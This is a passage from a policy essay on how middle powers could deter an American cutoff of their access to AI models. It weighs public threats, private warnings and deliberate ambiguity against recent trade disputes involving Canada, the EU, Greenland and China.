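Gradual progress may take longer than middle powers have. In an interview with the podcast host Danny Buerkli, Leicht discussed why the time left may be a few years rather than decades. In his import framework, he warns that countries that expect AI to be easy to find could end up "scrambling for AI access, however coercive, at the eleventh hour". Waiting could also rule out Forethought's two-stage plan.

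Suppose quiet diplomacy lowers the yearly chance of a cutoff by one percentage point in the first year, two in the second and three in the third. If access is worth 30, quiet diplomacy saves 1.8 over the three years, while the public declaration saves 9. The declaration is better unless it adds more than about 29 points of reprisal risk over those three years.

Supporters of restraint can reply that years of gradual progress are not wasted, because better-trained civil servants and stronger cyber defences are useful whatever Washington does. A country that makes threats before it has prepared a substitute for American AI may also have to back down within days. This reply is convincing for a country that is really preparing, but a government that is merely postponing an unpleasant decision can make the same argument. Ministers might therefore privately set a deadline for getting written terms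 on access, and change course if they miss it.

### Private warnings

To deter a cutoff of AI access, a threat only has to reach the officials who might order one, so a government can make it in private. For example, a Dutch minister could warn the US Commerce Secretary that a long cutoff would delay licences for new lithography machines. Because the warning would be private, Washington could restore access without admitting that it had given way.

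Suppose a private warning lowers the yearly chance of a cutoff from 20% to 15% but raises the chance of a reprisal by 2 points. With the same values as before, it reduces the expected loss from a cutoff by 1.5 and adds 0.5 in expected loss from a reprisal, for a net gain of 1. A public declaration that reduces the expected loss from a cutoff by 3 but raises the chance of a reprisal by 10 points has a net gain of only 0.5. The private warning deters less, but it is the better choice here because it is much less likely to provoke a reprisal.

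Private warnings are less believable than public ones because a government can drop them without its voters noticing. It could make a private warning more convincing by showing American officials a drafted order or a list of prepared measures. The warning could also leak, especially if all 27 EU governments have to agree on it, and the country could then face American anger before it had prepared its own public for a dispute. No known account of the June talks describes a private threat, so this approach remains untested.

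### Deliberate ambiguity

A government can also refuse to say how it would respond. In the earlier precommitment example, a chance of retaliation above 25% was enough to deter Washington, and American officials might believe the chance is that high even if the other country has promised nothing.

Washington itself makes ambiguous threats. In its November chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, but it did not specify which offence would bring which penalty. A middle power could similarly state that a cutoff would affect its decisions on export licences and leave the details open. This would commit it to less than a fixed rule would, but American officials might underestimate its resolve and go ahead with the cutoff.

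Tran studies a different kind of ambiguity, in which a country leaves unclear which superpower it will side with. South Korea relies on the United States for its security, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. A firm commitment to either side would be hard to reverse, so delay keeps several options open until the country knows more. Washington also has to consider that too much pressure could push South Korea towards China.

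After the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending American equipment to their Chinese factories without a licence for each shipment. The waivers gave the companies time to adjust, but in mid-2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them. Tran doesn't claim that South Korea planned its ambiguity, or that ambiguity alone won the waivers. The two companies' importance to American chip buyers may have mattered just as much.

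A country whose loyalty is unclear could also lose the trust it needs for access to restricted models. Chatham House warns that countries that mix American, Chinese and European suppliers may make all three suspicious, particularly in defence. Japan could avoid this problem by leaving no doubt about its alliance with the United States while declining to say what it would do if Washington cut off its access.

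## What happened when allies resisted American pressure?

No ally has openly threatened the United States over access to AI models, so the closest evidence on whether threats or restraint work better comes from trade disputes. Since 2025 Canada has dropped a tax on technology companies, the European Union has accepted a trade deal that favoured Washington, and European governments have prepared to retaliate over Greenland. China, by comparison, publicly restricted materials American industry needed, and Washington made concessions.

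### Canada's digital services tax

In 2020 Canada announced a 3% tax on the revenue that large technology companies, most of them American, earn from Canadian users. The first payments were due on 30 June 2025, but three days earlier Trump called off trade talks because of the tax. On 29 June Canada promised to stop collecting the tax and repeal it. Trump agreed to resume talks and aim for a deal by 21 July, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025).

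Canada's parliamentary budget officer had expected the digital services tax to raise about C$7 billion over five years. Canada gave it up in return for only a date for talks, which passed without a deal. On 1 August the United States raised its tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%.

Canada kept making concessions. It dropped many of its counter-tariffs in September 2025 and later rolled back a law on online streaming. But in July 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that countries "don't really get credit for doing something bad and then undoing it" (BNN Bloomberg's *Canada's concessions have meant little to Trump administration* (2026)).

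Canada might have done better by keeping the tax until it had a written offer, but better timing might not have saved the negotiations. The two countries had many other disputes, and in October 2025 Trump broke off talks again over a television advertisement in which Ontario's government quoted Ronald Reagan criticizing tariffs.

In June 2026, talks with Mexico, which had not retaliated against the 2025 tariffs, were moving forward, while Greer called Canada's remaining counter-tariffs "a problem" for negotiations (Global News' *Canada’s retaliatory tariffs ‘a problem’ for negotiations* (2026)). By July Mexico had formal negotiations and Canada did not. This is some of the best evidence for restraint, though Greer had an obvious interest in discouraging retaliation. Restraint also didn't free Mexico from pressure, since Washington was still investigating its trade practices in November.

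Canada became more confrontational in August 2026, when Washington planned 50% tariffs on US$20 billion of Canadian exports. Prime Minister Mark Carney rejected the American terms and announced retaliatory tariffs on steel and dairy products (Gulf News' *Canada PM says 'cannot accept' what US asked for on trade* (2026)). The United States imposed its tariffs, and Carney promised to respond "dollar for dollar" (The Globe and Mail's *Ottawa fires back after rejecting U.S. trade deal* (2026)).

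A few days later, Trump suggested that the American side had added new conditions at the last minute, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'Sounds like me'* (2026). If the United States can add demands on the final day, a government can't know what it will get in return for a concession. But the prospect of Canadian retaliation didn't prevent the tariffs in this case either.

### Europe's 15 per cent ceiling

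In July 2025 Trump threatened the EU with a 30% tariff from 1 August. EU governments approved counter-tariffs on €93 billion of American goods but suspended them after reaching a deal with Trump in Turnberry, Scotland. The EU agreed to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods, while the United States would charge 15% on most European goods and keep its 50% tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper (Thompson Hine, 2025).

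The two sides added detail on 21 August in their *Joint Statement Between the United States and the European Union* (2025). The EU "intends" to buy $750 billion of American energy by 2028, and European companies "are expected" to invest another $600 billion in the United States. These promises were fairly easy to make, because the European Commission buys little energy itself and cannot order companies to invest. The framework is also not legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund (2025) pointed out.

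In exchange, the United States promised that its 15% rate would include existing duties. It exempted aircraft and generic medicines from the additional tariff and offered to lower its tariffs on European cars. The EU ruled out network usage fees, which would have made large internet companies pay telecoms operators for carrying their traffic. But the joint statement does not mention the AI Act or the EU's main laws on digital platforms, so the EU made no explicit promise to change them.

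Europe's threat of counter-tariffs doesn't seem to have won it a better rate. Japan and South Korea got the same 15% without preparing a comparable package. The threat may have helped stop Trump from imposing the 30% tariff, but he also had other reasons to want a deal.

European governments were also worried about their security. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said at the time that the deal was about security and Ukraine as well as trade. The joint statement includes a plan to buy many more American weapons, which may keep Washington interested in the alliance but will also make Europe more reliant on American suppliers.

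The EU's concessions have brought more lasting relief than Canada's did. After the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's earlier tariffs in February 2026, the administration began replacing them under other laws. The European Commission called new duties in July "unjustified" but prioritized keeping the 15% ceiling, according to Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026).

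On 25 November the administration proposed tariffs of 20% to 40% on 14 trading partners, to counter what it called excess industrial capacity. It kept the agreed 15% ceiling for the EU, Japan and South Korea. "We're sticking to that," Greer said of the limits in existing deals (The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026)). The tariffs cannot take effect before a public hearing on 25 January 2027.

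The Commission rejected the finding that Europe had excess capacity and insisted that the 15% tariff ceiling apply "in full, including when combined with existing duties" (NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026)). It could make this demand immediately because the ceiling was a specific number.

Steel had no such protection. The joint statement promised only to "consider the possibility" of cooperation, and European steel and aluminium still faced duties of up to 50% in December 2026 (Euronews, *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?*, 2026). Bernd Lange, chair of the European Parliament's trade committee, accused Trump of using tariffs to extract ever more concessions from trading partners (Feng, *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒*, 2026). Canada's experience fits that description well. The EU has also faced repeated pressure but has so far kept the main concession it obtained.

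### The tariff threat over Greenland

In mid-January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and Britain, all of which had sent troops to Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory. The tariff would start at 10% on 1 February, rise to 25% on 1 June and last until the countries agreed to the "Complete and Total purchase of Greenland", according to The Washington Times (2026).

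The EU prepared to revive its €93 billion package. French President Emmanuel Macron publicly called on the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, while German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted to "avoid escalation". Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took a position between them, promising an "unflinching, united and proportional" response (Euronews (2026)).

Share prices fell sharply on Tuesday 20 January. The next day, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump ruled out taking Greenland by force. Within hours, after meeting NATO head Mark Rutte, he announced the "framework of a future deal" on Arctic security and dropped the tariff threat (Fortune (2026)). EU leaders met on Thursday without having to vote on retaliation. Von der Leyen said the countermeasures had "stayed on the table" (Parrock (2026)).

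Europe avoided the tariffs without carrying out any threat, so this episode is the best case for visible preparation. But several other things could explain the result. Investors were alarmed, American midterm elections were approaching, and Rutte had given Trump something he could present as a success. One EU diplomat told Parrock that Trump had "probably just invented his deal" to make his retreat look better. Von der Leyen, who had an interest in claiming some credit, accepted that other factors may have helped but argued that they would not have worked without European firmness and unity.

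These explanations overlap. Investors probably sold shares partly because they expected Europe to retaliate, in which case the countermeasures influenced Trump through the market as well as directly. The size of the American demand also made European resistance easier to believe. Denmark was very unlikely to sell Greenland to avoid a 10% tariff, and its neighbours could see that their own territory might be next.

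Rutte's role shows that quiet diplomacy is both useful and risky. He spoke politely in public and negotiated in person, but Trump had published one of Rutte's private messages earlier that week. A government that warns Washington privately therefore has to assume that its own voters may read the warning.

The dispute left open whether the EU would have used the Anti-Coercion Instrument. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, argue that Europe already has the tool it needs against coercion and lacks only the political will. As a partial remedy, Schaupp proposes in the Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* that the Commission, instead of a majority of member states, decide whether coercion is taking place. Member states would still control the response, but American lobbying would have one vote fewer at which to stop the process.

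### China's rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in the powerful magnets in cars, missiles and hard drives. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made with them. Some factories ran short within weeks, and Ford had to close a plant in Chicago for a week in May.

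In late May, Washington stopped American companies from selling chip-design software to China without a licence. It lifted the restriction in early July, after Beijing had agreed to speed up rare-earth exports. China therefore used its control over rare earths to regain access to American software, but it had that access before the dispute, and Washington had restricted it partly in response to China's rare-earth controls.

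China gained more in the next round. In September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. China announced much wider rare-earth controls in October, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, the United States suspended the blacklist extension for a year, dropped the new tariff threat and halved an existing 20% tariff. China paused its October controls, and in November 2026 it extended the pause until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)).

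Washington also relaxed its limits on sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China. Franklin (2026) thinks it wanted both to ease the tension over rare earths and to preserve American dominance of the chip market. China's control over rare earths may therefore have helped it obtain better AI chips, but Nvidia's commercial interests also favored the sales.

China's retaliation won relief from particular American measures, but the allies that made deals got much lower tariffs. Under the November 2026 proposal, Chinese goods would face a 20% tariff on top of roughly 25% left from Trump's first term, and the 20% would rise to 40% if the truce collapsed. EU goods would face 15% in total. Part of that gap predates the dispute and reflects American hostility to China as a rival.

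### What middle powers lack

Several middle powers control a scarce product as tightly as China does. But if the Netherlands stopped supplying lithography machines, it would take years to reduce the supply of AI chips, whereas the shortage of Chinese magnets closed a car plant in about a month. Withholding South Korean memory would work faster, but South Korea would lose far more than China does by withholding a few billion dollars' worth of metals.

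China also has a single government that can tighten or loosen its licences from one week to the next. A European response might need Dutch licences, German cooperation and agreement in Brussels. Canada can decide alone, but about three-quarters of its exports went to the United States in 2024, so a trade war hurts Canada much more than it hurts the United States.

The greatest difference between China and America's allies is that Washington defends the allies and can threaten to stop. Even if American officials never mention this threat, European ministers will think of it when they decide how hard to push, as Šefčovič's remark suggests.

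Greenland is a partial exception, since Europeans resisted American pressure despite relying on American protection. But the United States was demanding an ally's territory, which made compliance a less convincing way to stay safe. A dispute over a new AI model would rarely raise as much doubt about complying. The Dutch, for example, largely accepted American limits on ASML's sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

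### Comparing the disputes

All five responses below were public, although officials also negotiated in private.

| Dispute | American demand | Response | Cost | Result | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, June 2025 | Drop the digital tax | Dropped it | About C$7 billion over five years | Talks resumed; no deal by the deadline | Many other quarrels |
| EU, July 2025 | Better trade terms | Prepared counter-tariffs, then conceded | 15% tariff, purchases and market access | Ceiling still in place; steel excluded | Japan and South Korea got the same rate |
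| Greenland, January 2026 | Sale of Greenland | Prepared counter-tariffs; discussed the Anti-Coercion Instrument | Little, as no measures took effect | Tariff threat dropped | Markets, midterms, Rutte's talks |
| Canada, August 2026 | New trade terms | Refused and retaliated | 50% tariff on US$20 billion of exports | Higher tariffs on both sides | Terms changed late; Canada relies on US trade |
| China, 2025 | End rare-earth curbs and accept higher tariffs | Restricted rare earths | Lost sales and American countermeasures | Some American controls and tariffs eased | Both sides wanted a truce |

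Visible counter-threats worked best when they could hurt the United States quickly and Trump had a way to retreat. China could stop factories, and Europe's plans to retaliate added to the alarm in financial markets. In both cases, a meeting then gave Trump an agreement to announce. Canada's counter-tariffs in August 2026 were real but much less frightening, and they came after talks had failed.

Concessions worked best when allies got a specific limit in return. The EU has been able to hold Washington to a 15% tariff ceiling through a court defeat and a new round of tariffs. Canada dropped its digital services tax first and received only a promise to talk. The EU's concessions are also ongoing, so if Washington broke the ceiling, Brussels could restore its own tariffs or stop encouraging purchases from the US. Canada could pass its tax again, but that would start a new dispute.

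Five disputes are too few to establish either pattern. They are also not fully independent, because the same American president was in office each time and the EU used the same list of counter-tariffs twice. They are not a random sample either, since they are among the most famous disputes of the period.

Quiet diplomacy probably works more often than the public record suggests. Suppose allies quietly resist 20 American demands and succeed half the time. Officials who grant exemptions have little reason to announce them, so perhaps one of the ten successes becomes public. Failures are more visible because a tariff or a ban follows, so perhaps five of the ten become public. Newspapers would then report one success and five failures, which implies a success rate of 17% instead of the actual 50%.

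The record of public threats has its own bias. Governments may make them mostly when they expect Washington to give way, which would make threats look more effective than they are. Or they may make them only when quieter methods have failed, as Canada did in August 2026, which would make threats look less effective than they are.

### How far tariffs resemble access to AI

The EU's trade deal directly links trade to AI. In the joint statement, the EU plans to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt technology security rules in line with American ones. Once it has such rules, the United States "will endeavor to facilitate such exports". That promise has no quantity, deadline or penalty, so Europe would have trouble proving a breach, whereas any importer can check whether a tariff exceeds 15%. The promise also covers only chips, not models, so it did not help Europeans when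 they lost access to Fable 5.

A tariff makes trade more expensive, but goods usually keep moving while governments argue. American courts took about a year to strike down Trump's earlier tariffs, in lawsuits brought by American importers and states. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models stopped the service within hours and ended after 18 days.

In a tariff dispute, the other country also usually knows what Washington wants. It can refuse, as Denmark did, or agree in exchange for something, as the EU did. In June, by contrast, Washington asked the allies for nothing. The trade cases are a better guide to the situation Draghi fears, in which access to models depends on changes to Europe's digital rules or taxes. Canada's experience suggests that a government in that position should be very wary of changing its law before it has a written commitment on access.

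Investors might restrain Washington in an AI dispute, as they may have done over Greenland. If an order barred Europeans from every leading American model, shares in Microsoft, Google's parent company and other suppliers would probably fall at once. An order blocking access to a single restricted cyber model would cost those companies little, and most investors might not notice it. Pressure from investors would therefore give the least protection to the cyber defenders and military planners who are most likely to lose access.
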